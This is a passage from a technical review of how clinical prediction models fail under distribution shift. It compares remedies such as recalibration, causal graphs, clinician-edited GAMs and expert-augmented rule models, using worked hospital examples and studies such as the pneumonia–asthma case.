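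This adjustment can go wrong if something other than prevalence changed. At the new hospital with wider testing, shifting the predictions to match the average risk of 20% gives tested patients a 37% risk and untested patients 3.5%. The true figures are 32% and 8%, so the model looks correct on average but gives untested patients less than half their real risk.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating a model before investigating why it is miscalibrated. They imagine a model from Hospital A that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The model was miscalibrated because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently. The best choice of model depends on facts that neither hospital's data contain.

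| What the pathologists know | Best model |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's approach is typical and B's is unusual | The original, in most places |
| Hospital B's approach is typical and A's is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most places |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever matches the local approach |
| A third approach is also common | One of the two, or a third model, depending on the local approach |
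| Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach | The original, even at Hospital B |

The last row gives the best reason to ask experts, because Hospital B's outcomes would support recalibration until its pathologists changed their approach.

The cause of a shift matters when choosing a remedy, as two cases show. Family history predicted prostate cancer risk more strongly in clinical records than in a screening trial. The trial recorded it for everyone, while doctors tended to note it only when a relative's cancer was aggressive or came early. A hospital can use this explanation to choose a model without first collecting its own outcome data. In the other case, two dementia models remained miscalibrated after analysts refitted the intercept, apparently because the effects of predictors such as cholesterol vary with age.

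Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can validate a model for itself. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. The researchers do not oppose recalibration once someone understands why the model failed, but they accept that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may be lacking. Many of the explanations they collect are tentative because investigators proposed them after the model had failed.

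### Four stages from problem to remedy

Butler and colleagues organise the choice of remedy into four stages:

1. **Problem conceptualisation.** Clinicians and engineers decide what to predict, from which inputs and in which settings. They also ask whether the data lack an important variable that someone could collect.
2. **Causal description.** They draw the causal graph with its shift variables, and add anything they know about the size or form of the changes.
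3. **Feasibility.** They check whether the stable inputs predict well enough, and whether a solution fits limits on things like privacy, computing power and cost. They also decide whether the model may adapt to new data after deployment.
4. **Deployment strategy.** They choose among the methods that remain, if possible by comparing them on data.

The team may have to return to an earlier stage, and the framework does not promise a single answer.

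One case study is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. The outcome is the biopsy result. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion, and these markings appear in the photograph. In the causal graph, the disease affects how the skin looks, which affects both the photograph and the doctor's decision to mark the skin. An arrow runs from the shift variable to the markings because dermatologists have different marking habits.

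At the feasibility stage, the team can use photographs from several sites to check whether the lesion alone gives enough information for the prediction. It can then use a generative model to paint over the markings before training, or train on groups of photographs with different markings so that the model learns to ignore them.

Like the test order in the hospital example, a marking records a doctor's suspicion, so removing it discards real information. Even without the markings, the model might still need prior correction. Butler and colleagues note that sites may differ in whom they refer or biopsy, so the share of photographs that show melanoma could differ too.

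The dementia model described earlier has two inputs, the donepezil prescription and p-tau217, a marker measured in blood or spinal fluid. In the graph, brain degeneration, which nobody observes directly, affects the prescription, the marker and the outcome. The shift variable points only at the prescription, because clinics have different prescribing policies.

The marker is therefore a stable input, and the main recommendation is to use it alone. The team could keep donepezil in the model if a stress test shows that changes in prescribing would do little harm, or if data from the new clinic are available before deployment, so that the team can reweight for the local prescribing policy.

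This recommendation assumes that donepezil doesn't affect whether dementia becomes severe. If the drug lowered that risk, prescribing policy would still affect the outcome after the prescription was dropped from the model's inputs. A model that used only the marker would then overestimate risk at clinics that treat more patients early. A neurologist should check this assumption before the team drops the input.

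### Why published recommendations differ

Recommendations partly depend on what data an analyst has. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, write for researchers who have no data from the new setting. If the inputs are mainly what will change, they recommend training on several settings and learning relationships that hold in all of them. If the link between inputs and outcome may change, they suggest simpler models or robust training. They do not recommend reweighting towards the new setting, because that would require input data from it.

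Ploddi and colleagues cover methods for both situations. The 18 papers they reviewed, from searches that ended in August 2023, include weighting methods that need inputs from the new population and causal methods that may not need them but rely on a correct graph. Swaminathan and colleagues start later still, after outcomes from the new hospital have shown that the model is miscalibrated. In all three sources, the remedy depends on the kind of change, but none shows that choosing a remedy this way works better than using one default method everywhere. Ploddi and colleagues call for comparisons of the methods on simulated and real data.

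A case from Duan and colleagues shows how asking experts could help. In September 2013, a US online shop built a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Because outcomes took a year to observe, the latest customers with known outcomes had joined in September 2012. In October 2012, the shop had launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, though it had never before offered more than 20% off. The model's area under the ROC curve was about 7% lower for customers who joined after the promotion. Large discounts by email had changed from a sign that a customer would leave to a sign that they would stay.

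Robust training on the older customers raised the average area from 0.659 to 0.689 over six later months. But the marketing staff had known about the promotion for almost a year when the model was built. If they had warned that it might change why customers leave, the bottom row of the table would have applied. Outcomes for the first customers to join under the promotion were due from October 2013, so the shop could have waited a month and begun collecting relevant data.

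### Testing the assumption on a small sample

Experts can be wrong about what has changed, so it helps to check their answer before choosing a remedy. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, check it with a causal graph and a modest labelled sample from the new setting. For each variable, they reweight the cases so that its direct causes have the same distribution in both settings. If the variable's average still differs by more than chance would explain, they draw an arrow to it from the shift variable.

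They tried this on a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. On US patients, its accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was about 13 points. The tests found that everything in the simplified graph had changed:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40.
- Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex.
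- The photographs differed among patients with the same age, sex and diagnosis.

No single row of the table would have covered this.

The other model used health records to predict stays of more than three days in intensive care. The team trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units at the same hospital. Patients' age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed directly between the units, so dropping every unstable input would have left the model with no inputs.

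The team also tried a remedy that used only data from the general units, adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups. This reduced the accuracy gap between the groups from 7% to 0.8% in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap grew to 11.4%. An intensive care doctor could probably have predicted the complex shift before anyone trained the model. The researchers say it was not surprising clinically, because the reason for admission affects nearly everything else and was missing from the data.

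A mechanism may have changed even if a test finds no difference. Suppose the new hospital confirms the diagnoses of 100 random patients and 20 are sick. That rules out a prevalence of 50%, but the true figure could be from about 13% to 29%. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the tests to find problems, not to certify that inputs are safe. When no algorithm fits, they suggest changing the project, for example by having the model outline a lesion instead of diagnosing it.

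For images, unlabelled data can help identify which kind of shift has occurred. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resample the old images to match it. They attribute the shift to prevalence if the old and new images then look alike, and conclude that the images themselves have changed if differences remain. The method distinguished the two in X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, using test samples of 100 to 1,000 images. An image has many features that can reveal a new scanner, whereas the hospital's order records contain only a yes or no for each patient.

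When labelled cases show that accuracy has dropped, an analyst can also estimate how much each mechanism contributed to the drop. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this by reweighting the training data to imitate one change at a time, such as a new annotation style while the imaging stays the same. If annotation accounts for most of the drop, relabelling is likely to help more than harmonising the scans.

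### When experts disagree

Suppose the ward doctor at the new hospital says that testing has widened, while a public health doctor thinks there is an outbreak. Both explanations fit the 50% testing rate. The analyst can calculate each remedy's log loss under each explanation, using the same numbers as before.

| Remedy | Risk if tested / untested | Loss if testing has widened | Loss if illness has risen |
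|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 50% / 6% | 0.488 | 0.654 |
| Correct for higher prevalence | 80% / 20% | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Correct for wider testing | 32% / 8% | 0.453 | 0.780 |
| Drop the test order | 20% / 20% | 0.500 | 0.916 |
| Compromise | 60% / 15% | 0.544 | 0.551 |

Each correction is the best choice if its own explanation is true, but does worse than no correction if the other explanation is true. Dropping the order is no safer, because a predictor that is stable when testing changes is not stable when prevalence changes. The compromise is never the best choice, but its loss is acceptable under both explanations.

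The disagreement matters if staff start treatment when the predicted risk is above a certain level. It makes no difference if they only use the model to decide whom to see first, because every remedy except dropping the test order puts tested patients ahead of untested ones.

If some outcomes from the new setting are known, they can help settle disagreements about the experts' assumptions. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, collect the sets of inputs that would be stable under at least one of the graphs and shifts that experts consider possible. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. Two causes of the disease are known to be stable inputs, one symptom is known to be unstable, and the experts are unsure whether another symptom is stable.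 That leaves two candidate models, one with the uncertain symptom and one without it.

The analyst trains every candidate model on the plentiful old data, then splits the new cases in half. The analyst trains a fresh model on the first half and discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from the fresh model's. If no candidate survives, the analyst uses the fresh model, which protects against all the experts being wrong. Otherwise, the analyst uses the second half to blend the surviving candidates and repeatedly remove those whose predictions are far from the blend's.

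Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that the number of new cases needed to choose among candidates grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Halving the difference in error between the candidates doubles the number of cases needed. If the difference is too small for the sample, no method can reliably pick the better candidate, though a wrong choice then increases error only slightly. It is therefore reasonable to keep a minority expert's graph in the comparison, since an extra candidate requires little more data.

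### Changes that are hard to draw

Many changes in hospitals do not fit into a causal graph, a serious objection that Butler and colleagues raise themselves. Workflows, policy targets, resource allocation and professional norms can affect a model's performance as much as a new scanner does, and how they do so may be hard to describe mathematically. For example, a new head of department might gradually make junior doctors less willing to order tests without asking.

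They reply that causal graphs remain valuable for the changes people can describe, and that hospitals should combine them with a study of how the organisation works. They argue that changes nobody can model formally might still be addressed systematically, and mention separate work on how to do this.

The reply leaves much of the objection unanswered because it does not explain how such a study would lead to a remedy. Still, a graph does not need to represent the department's culture in full. If the ward doctor reports that attitudes to testing are changing, the analyst can draw an arrow from the shift variable to the test order and treat this as a change in practice with no known limit. This is harder when the staff have not noticed the change, or when it affects so many mechanisms at once that no input remains stable.

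## Can experts spot unreliable patterns by inspecting a trained model?

The methods so far start with what people know about the hospital. An analyst can also train the model first and then ask clinicians which of its learned patterns look wrong. The clinicians then only have to judge specific claims about patients, instead of thinking of everything that might change.

Experts do seem to find it easier to react to learned rules than to write their own. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict unplanned medical visits from symptoms that 214 patients recorded in a smartphone app. An expert first wrote warning signs from scratch, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and a cough. These rules caught none of the 54 unplanned visits. Rules learned from the data were weak too, with a recall of 19% and only 5%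 of alarms correct. But two cancer specialists understood the learned rules and could suggest changes, such as adding a condition or ordering a blood test before calling the patient in. The researchers say only that some of these changes could make the alarms more precise.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the best-known example of a suspicious pattern. A project in the mid-1990s predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients.

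The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made it true. In a causal graph, asthma affects care, care affects survival, and the shift variable points at care because using the model would change who receives it. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it is used for treatment decisions. An insurer that only forecasts deaths does not change who gets intensive care.

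The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. The team could have corrected the networks' treatment of asthma, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

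The caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, and in it chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The original project had missed both patterns. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors order it less often for patients who look well, as with the test in the hospital example.

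### Editing a model by hand

The readable model is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve that a clinician can inspect and redraw without changing the others. (The pneumonia model also has a few terms for pairs of inputs.) In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves on screen. The program shows which patients each edit affects and how the edit changes accuracy.

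The team, which included physicians, used the program on the pneumonia model and set the effect of asthma to zero. They also found that the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually robust, but the team had no good evidence for this, so they raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients used to check the model and added two false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

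The small drop in performance is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the edit was right, because the patients used to check it came from the training data, where the old pattern still holds.

Experts may also know the direction of a correction but not its size. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die without it. About 11% of all patients in the real dataset died, so setting the asthma effect to zero would raise a typical asthma patient's predicted risk from 5% to roughly 11%, still far below the 20% risk of death if sent home. Experts cannot estimate the 20% from the records, because hospitals rarely sent these patients home. Wang, Kale and colleagues call their edit conservative and say further experiments are needed.

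Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining might not achieve even this much, because the model also uses wheezing and chronic lung disease and could learn part of the same pattern from them.

People also disagree about what to edit. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan repayment model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five thought this made sense, since such applicants may have little experience with credit. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Another kept it, and one wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that the program would let people add whatever relationship they wanted. The program records every edit and can undo it, but Wang, Kale and colleagues concede that this does not rule out harmful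 edits.

### Expert-augmented machine learning

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, replace editing by hand with a survey and a formula. Their method works as follows:

1. Train boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
2. Turn the paths through the trees into rules, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". Each rule defines a subgroup of patients.
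3. Select the most useful rules with lasso regression, which gives most rules a weight of zero.
4. Ask clinicians to rate each subgroup's risk relative to all patients on a five-point scale, without showing them the actual risk.
5. Rank the rules by the subgroups' actual risk in the data, then by the clinicians' average rating, and take the difference between the two ranks.
6. Divide this difference by the standard deviation (SD) of the clinicians' ratings.
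7. Refit the model, either shrinking the weights of disputed rules or dropping the most disputed ones.

In its simplest form, the version that shrinks weights minimises:

prediction error + λ × Σ (|difference in rank| / SD) × |weight of the rule|

The sum runs over all the rules. When λ is zero, the clinicians' answers have no effect. When λ is very large, only rules with the same position in both rankings remain in the model.

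Dividing by the SD gives more influence to ratings on which clinicians agree. In a later study of children on ventilators, one rule's ranks were 9 places apart and its SD was 0.29, so its score was 31. Another rule's ranks were 22 places apart, but it scored only 21 because its SD was 1.06. This weighting makes sense if disagreement among clinicians reflects uncertainty, but it also gives the most influence to mistakes they all share.

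### The first study

Gennatas and colleagues predicted which of 24,508 intensive care patients, treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, would die in hospital. Their method produced 126 rules from 17 inputs, and 15 clinicians rated the rules, each taking about 41 minutes. The ratings mostly matched the data, but the rules where the two differed most led the researchers to two problems.

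One problem was a miscoded variable. The Glasgow coma scale measures how responsive a patient is, which staff cannot assess properly in someone with a breathing tube. The database gave these intubated patients the lowest possible score, as if they were in a deep coma. Of the patients without a tube who scored below 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients. Some low-scoring subgroups therefore had fewer deaths than the clinicians expected.

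The other problem was a hidden confounder, or unrecorded common cause. One input measured how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, with higher values being better. The researchers had filled in the average for the 54% of patients who had no measurement. Of these patients, 94% had no breathing tube, whereas 60% of those with measured values had one. A value just above the average therefore indicated that a patient probably had a tube, and the model had learned to treat it as a bad sign. Among patients with values above about 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one.

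The researchers then tested the model on two other datasets. One contained the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded some variables, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012. Dropping disputed rules made predictions worse on held-out data that resembled the training data, but dropping the most disputed rules improved predictions on both of the other datasets, although keeping only the 53 least disputed rules meant dropping too many.

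Models limited to the less disputed rules needed about 400 training patients to reach their best performance, compared with about 800 for models that could use all the rules. Even with 6,400 training patients, the limited models had a significantly higher area under the ROC curve (p = 0.001). This is good evidence that the clinicians' ratings made the models more robust to recoding and the passage of a few years. But all the patients came from one hospital, so it is only weak evidence that the ratings would help when a model is moved to another.

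Choosing λ is also difficult in practice. If an analyst tunes it on enough data like the training data, the best value is zero, because every learned pattern still holds there. Gennatas and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on one independent dataset and testing on another, ideally from different institutions. A developer with no data from elsewhere has to guess how far to trust the clinicians.

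### Two later studies

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used the method to predict whether doctors would successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. They trained the model in one paediatric intensive care unit and tested it on later patients there and on patients in a second unit. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules. The team tried seven ways of using the ratings, and this table shows five of them.

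| Model | Area under the ROC curve, same unit | Area, second unit | Difference from original, second unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 | |
| Disputed rules shrunk | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 | 0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
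| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

None of the seven versions improved on the original in the first unit. All did slightly better in the second, and for three the interval excluded zero. But the team had no third dataset for choosing among the versions, so the best result is the highest of seven on the test data. Both units belong to the same medical centre and use the same brand of record system. Digitale and colleagues say the gain is unlikely to matter clinically, presumably because the two units' patients were fairly similar.

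They also point out that the adjusted models lost less performance between the two units. This is partly because these models performed worse in the first unit. With 11 rules dropped, the loss was 0.013 smaller than the original model's, but about two-thirds of that difference came from the lower starting performance.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the experts. The team refitted the adjusted models with ridge regression, but the original model used lasso, and the comparison lacks a ridge model with all 46 rules and no expert input.

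Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave clinicians a larger role. Their system uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen to warn of dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours. They trained it on 1,702 patients in Guangzhou and tested it on 4,177 in Boston, a much bigger change of setting than in the other two studies.

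The team extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and used lasso to reduce them to 389. Three clinicians scored each rule's plausibility. The team dropped rules with both the lowest plausibility score and an accuracy in the bottom third, leaving 180. Fifteen clinicians then looked at the cases that triggered each rule and changed its conditions, and a computer search reset the thresholds.

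On test patients from Guangzhou, the F1 score rose from 0.48 for the first set of rules to 0.52 after lasso and 0.56 after the experts' changes. In Boston, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the random forest at its best threshold. But the study reports no Boston score for the 389 rules before the experts changed them, so the better Boston result could come from the lasso selection or the new thresholds. The final system also gave less warning, with a median lead time of 20 minutes, compared with 40 for the random forest at that threshold.

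### What a disagreement means

When experts and a model disagree, the cause may be a fault in the data, as with the coma scores, or a real pattern that depends on how a hospital treats its patients, as with asthma. The experts may also be wrong, as in the Boston study, where clinicians overestimated the risk of patients over 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition and underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen.

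The most disputed rule in the study of children probably involved an expert error too. It described children who had been intubated for only 12 hours. On a scale from 1st (lowest) to 46th (highest), the experts ranked their chance of successful extubation 43rd. The training data put it 1st, because none of these children came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the experts pictured children whom doctors already considered ready after 12 hours, and who therefore had healthy lungs. But the rule covered children at the 12-hour mark whether or not they were ready, and most were not. The study had also excluded intubations shorter than 24 hours, which probably helps explain why there were no successful extubations.

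Dropping this rule alone produced a gain of 0.006 in the second unit, compared with 0.007 for the best version. If the experts did misread the rule, much of the improvement may have come from a lucky mistake.

The formula penalises all disputed rules in the same way, but the right remedy depends on the cause of the dispute. Miscoded scores need correcting, a pattern that depends on treatment needs a decision about how staff will use the model, and a rule that the experts misread should stay. The list of disputed rules may therefore be more useful than the automatic adjustment. In the Boston study, it led the researchers to recover each patient's intubation status from a later version of the database. Adding that status to the inputs would address the problem more directly than shrinking the rules that acted as proxies for it.

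Agreement between experts and a model can also mislead. The oxygen measure was the most important input both in a model of patients' deaths and in a model of the clinicians' ratings, so a list of important inputs would have shown no conflict. But the clinicians relied on it for what it shows about the lungs, while the model of deaths used it largely to detect breathing tubes.

The hospital example has a similar problem. Clinicians would agree that tested patients are more likely to be sick, so the model's rule would get little or no penalty. Even a doctor who knew about the new hospital's admission panel might give the same rating, because the 32% risk among tested patients there is still above the 20% average. The model is wrong about how much higher the risk is, which the rating scale doesn't record.

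If the panel only starts next month, nothing in the trained model will look wrong. The analyst can still use the learned rules to ask experts what produces each pattern, as well as whether it looks right. If a doctor replies that staff order the test when they are worried about a patient, the analyst can then ask whether that practice is about to change.

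## Do predictors chosen for causal reasons do better on new data?

When clinicians rated a model's learned rules, the gains on new data were small. A simpler proposal is to use only the causes of the outcome as inputs, because a cause should act the same way everywhere, while other associations may depend on local habits. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and found none where the causal models did better.

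### Sixteen tasks

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several settings, such as different states or racial groups, so researchers can train a model on some and test it on another. Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research, official sources and advice from a medical practitioner.

| Group | Rule for including an input | Examples for predicting diabetes |
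|---|---|---|
| Causal | It almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | It is in the causal group, or it plausibly affects the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect it | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

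The diabetes data have 25 inputs, of which 4 are causal, 17 are causal or arguably causal, and 6 are anti-causal. In the data for predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 inputs count as causal.

The researchers trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new settings, allowing for sampling error. In 7 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Their accuracy also held up no better between settings, and in 7 tasks it fell significantly further than that of the models that used every input.

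Even the anti-causal inputs helped when added to the causal ones, raising accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had them. Models using only anti-causal inputs did no better in the original setting than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reran eight of the tasks, and its averages show how large the differences are. XGBoost combines many decision trees. Group DRO trains a model to reduce error on the group where error is highest, while IRM and VREx are designed to learn relationships that hold across the training settings.

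| Accuracy in the new setting | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost, the best method, scored about 7 percentage points lower with the strict selection than with all inputs, but only 0.3 points lower with the broader selection. Three of the other methods did slightly better with the broader selection than with all inputs. These averages come from randomly chosen model settings instead of tuned ones, so differences of a point or less mean little. The evidence is therefore much stronger against keeping only undisputed causes than against removing inputs that have no plausible effect on the outcome.

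Nastl and Hardt probably misclassified some inputs, so they trained another 468,000 models to check whether this mattered. They removed each causal input in turn, added single inputs to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Models that used every input still did best, except at predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, some models did better in the new setting without the input for the skill the question tested, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer. The researchers could not explain this.

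The researchers could run learning methods designed to find causal relationships on eight tasks, and these methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that search the data for causes usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

### Causes that the selection leaves out

In theory, a model that uses only the direct causes of an outcome has the lowest worst-case error over all possible changes to the inputs, however large. This holds if the inputs include every direct cause and the outcome's own mechanism stays the same. The result is narrower than a general claim that causal predictors work better. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute it, but they conclude that data like theirs are unlikely to meet the assumptions.

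In the diabetes task, for example, the strict group leaves out obesity because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. But if obesity is more common in the new setting, people with the same sex, education, marital status and smoking history will have a higher risk of diabetes there. In the causal graph, a path from the shift variable through obesity to diabetes stays open, so a model that uses only the four "causal" inputs is not a stable predictor. This may be why the strict models often lost more accuracy than the others.

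A cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved students' results much more in Tennessee than in California. In such a case, no choice of inputs makes the prediction stable.

### Extra inputs as stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues argue that omitted causes explain the benchmark results. If a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, and is more common in the new setting, an input that only reflects this factor can improve predictions. In a simulation with a known hidden cause, adding such inputs reduced the error.

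The argument assumes that only the hidden cause changes, and that the stand-in reflects it equally well everywhere. The earlier lung cancer example shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of smokers and 2% of other patients have lung cancer, and that doctors give aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of others. At the training hospital, 20% of patients smoke, but the records don't include smoking. A model that doesn't use aspirin as a predictor estimates a 3.6% risk for everyone. A model that does use it estimates 7.5% for patients who take aspirin and 2.2% for the rest.

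| New hospital | True average risk | Average prediction without aspirin | Average prediction with aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of patients smoke, same prescribing | 6.0% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 20% of patients smoke, everyone gets aspirin | 3.6% | 3.6% | 7.5% |

Using aspirin as a proxy for smoking improves predictions at the first hospital but worsens them at the second. Whether to keep it as a predictor depends on which mechanism will change, and a doctor at the new hospital may know that.

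The argument that hidden causes explain the benchmark results is stronger than the evidence for it. Reddy and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest what the hidden causes might be. They also estimated how much information the setting adds about the outcome once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit, yet seven of their eight estimates are above 1.8, so the estimates cannot be right. Even if a large value were correct, it could reflect either a hidden cause or a change in how the outcome arises.

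### How large the change has to be

Another reply is that the benchmark shifts are too mild for stable predictors to pay off. Kostin and colleagues put numbers on this in a version of their skin cancer example. The outcome Y has two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. In the new setting, the mechanism of the first symptom, X₃, adds an extra t. A model with all four inputs gives X₃ a weight of one third, so its predictions are off by an extra t/3. Its average squared error is therefore 1/3 + t²/9.

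| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the unchanged symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who knows that only the first symptom will change can drop it, which improves predictions once t exceeds about 1.2. Dropping both symptoms improves predictions only when t exceeds about 2.4. Similarly, in the hospital example, the original model is better than the stable predictor until the testing rate among healthy patients passes about 45%. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal inputs did best only when the shift was strong.

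The claim that the shifts are mild is only a partly convincing defence of causal selection. The benchmark settings differ in ways that real users would meet, and XGBoost's average accuracy with all inputs fell from 85% to 77% between settings, which is hard to call mild. The shifts may instead involve changes in omitted causes or in how the outcome itself arises, and keeping the recorded causes gives no protection against either.

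The value of causal knowledge also depends on how many outcomes are available from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues simulated their example with four and with eight new cases, and varied how much the analyst knew about the graph and the shift. This knowledge made almost no difference when t was small, because the procedure correctly chose the model with all the inputs, and little difference when t was large, because even a few cases were enough to rule out the bad models. At intermediate values of t, four cases were too few to reject the bad candidates reliably, and the error tended to be larger when the analyst knew less and had more candidates to consider. This disadvantage was smaller with eight cases.

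They also tested their procedure on a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with lamps, filters and sensors. After an unfamiliar change to the tunnel, the model trained on pooled data from the old settings had the largest error. Anchor regression had somewhat lower error, and a method that keeps only the inputs common to every stable-looking set had lower error still. The new procedure had low error with only a few new cases, but its candidate models came from statistical tests across the old settings, not from knowledge of the tunnel. In a second experiment, on gene activity, no candidates passed those tests, so the researchers tried all 512 possible sets of inputs. Both experiments support using a few new outcomes to choose between models, but neither tests the use of expert knowledge.

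### Drawing the graph first

Dementia researchers have tested causal selection with a graph drawn in advance. Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, reviewed the literature to draw a graph of what affects cognitive impairment and what it affects. They compared it with data on 1,737 people from clinics in the United States and Canada, and added 13 arrows where the data contradicted it. Then they fitted equations to the arrows and used them to simulate a training population and four new ones:

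- one with an average age of 35 instead of about 73
- one with an average age of 65
- one where 5% of people carried the gene variant APOE ε4, instead of 47%
- one where a different mechanism set the level of tau protein

Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and actual risk. In the youngest population, this gap grew by 0.9 percentage points for a logistic regression that used only direct causes, by 30 points for one that used only consequences, such as brain volume and memory scores, and by 3.1 points for one that used all the inputs. In the population with fewer APOE ε4 carriers, the causes-only and consequences-only models differed by less than a point.

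The model with all the inputs still ranked patients better than the causes-only model in every population. A clinic deciding whom to examine first would therefore prefer the full model. A clinic that acts on the exact risk might prefer the causes-only model or recalibrate the full one.

This fits the prediction by Piccininni and colleagues that models based on causes should keep their calibration better, but the test favoured such models. Fehr and colleagues generated the data from the same graph they used to choose the inputs, so the graph could not be wrong. The fitted equations also implied, oddly, that ageing slightly lowers the risk of impairment, probably because the study included only people aged 55 to 90. As a result, making the population almost 40 years younger barely changed how common impairment was. Fehr and colleagues had no real data from elsewhere to check their results against.

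Whether an input is a cause or an effect also depends on the exact outcome being predicted. In this graph, tau is a cause of cognitive impairment, but in the earlier example it is an effect of Alzheimer's disease.

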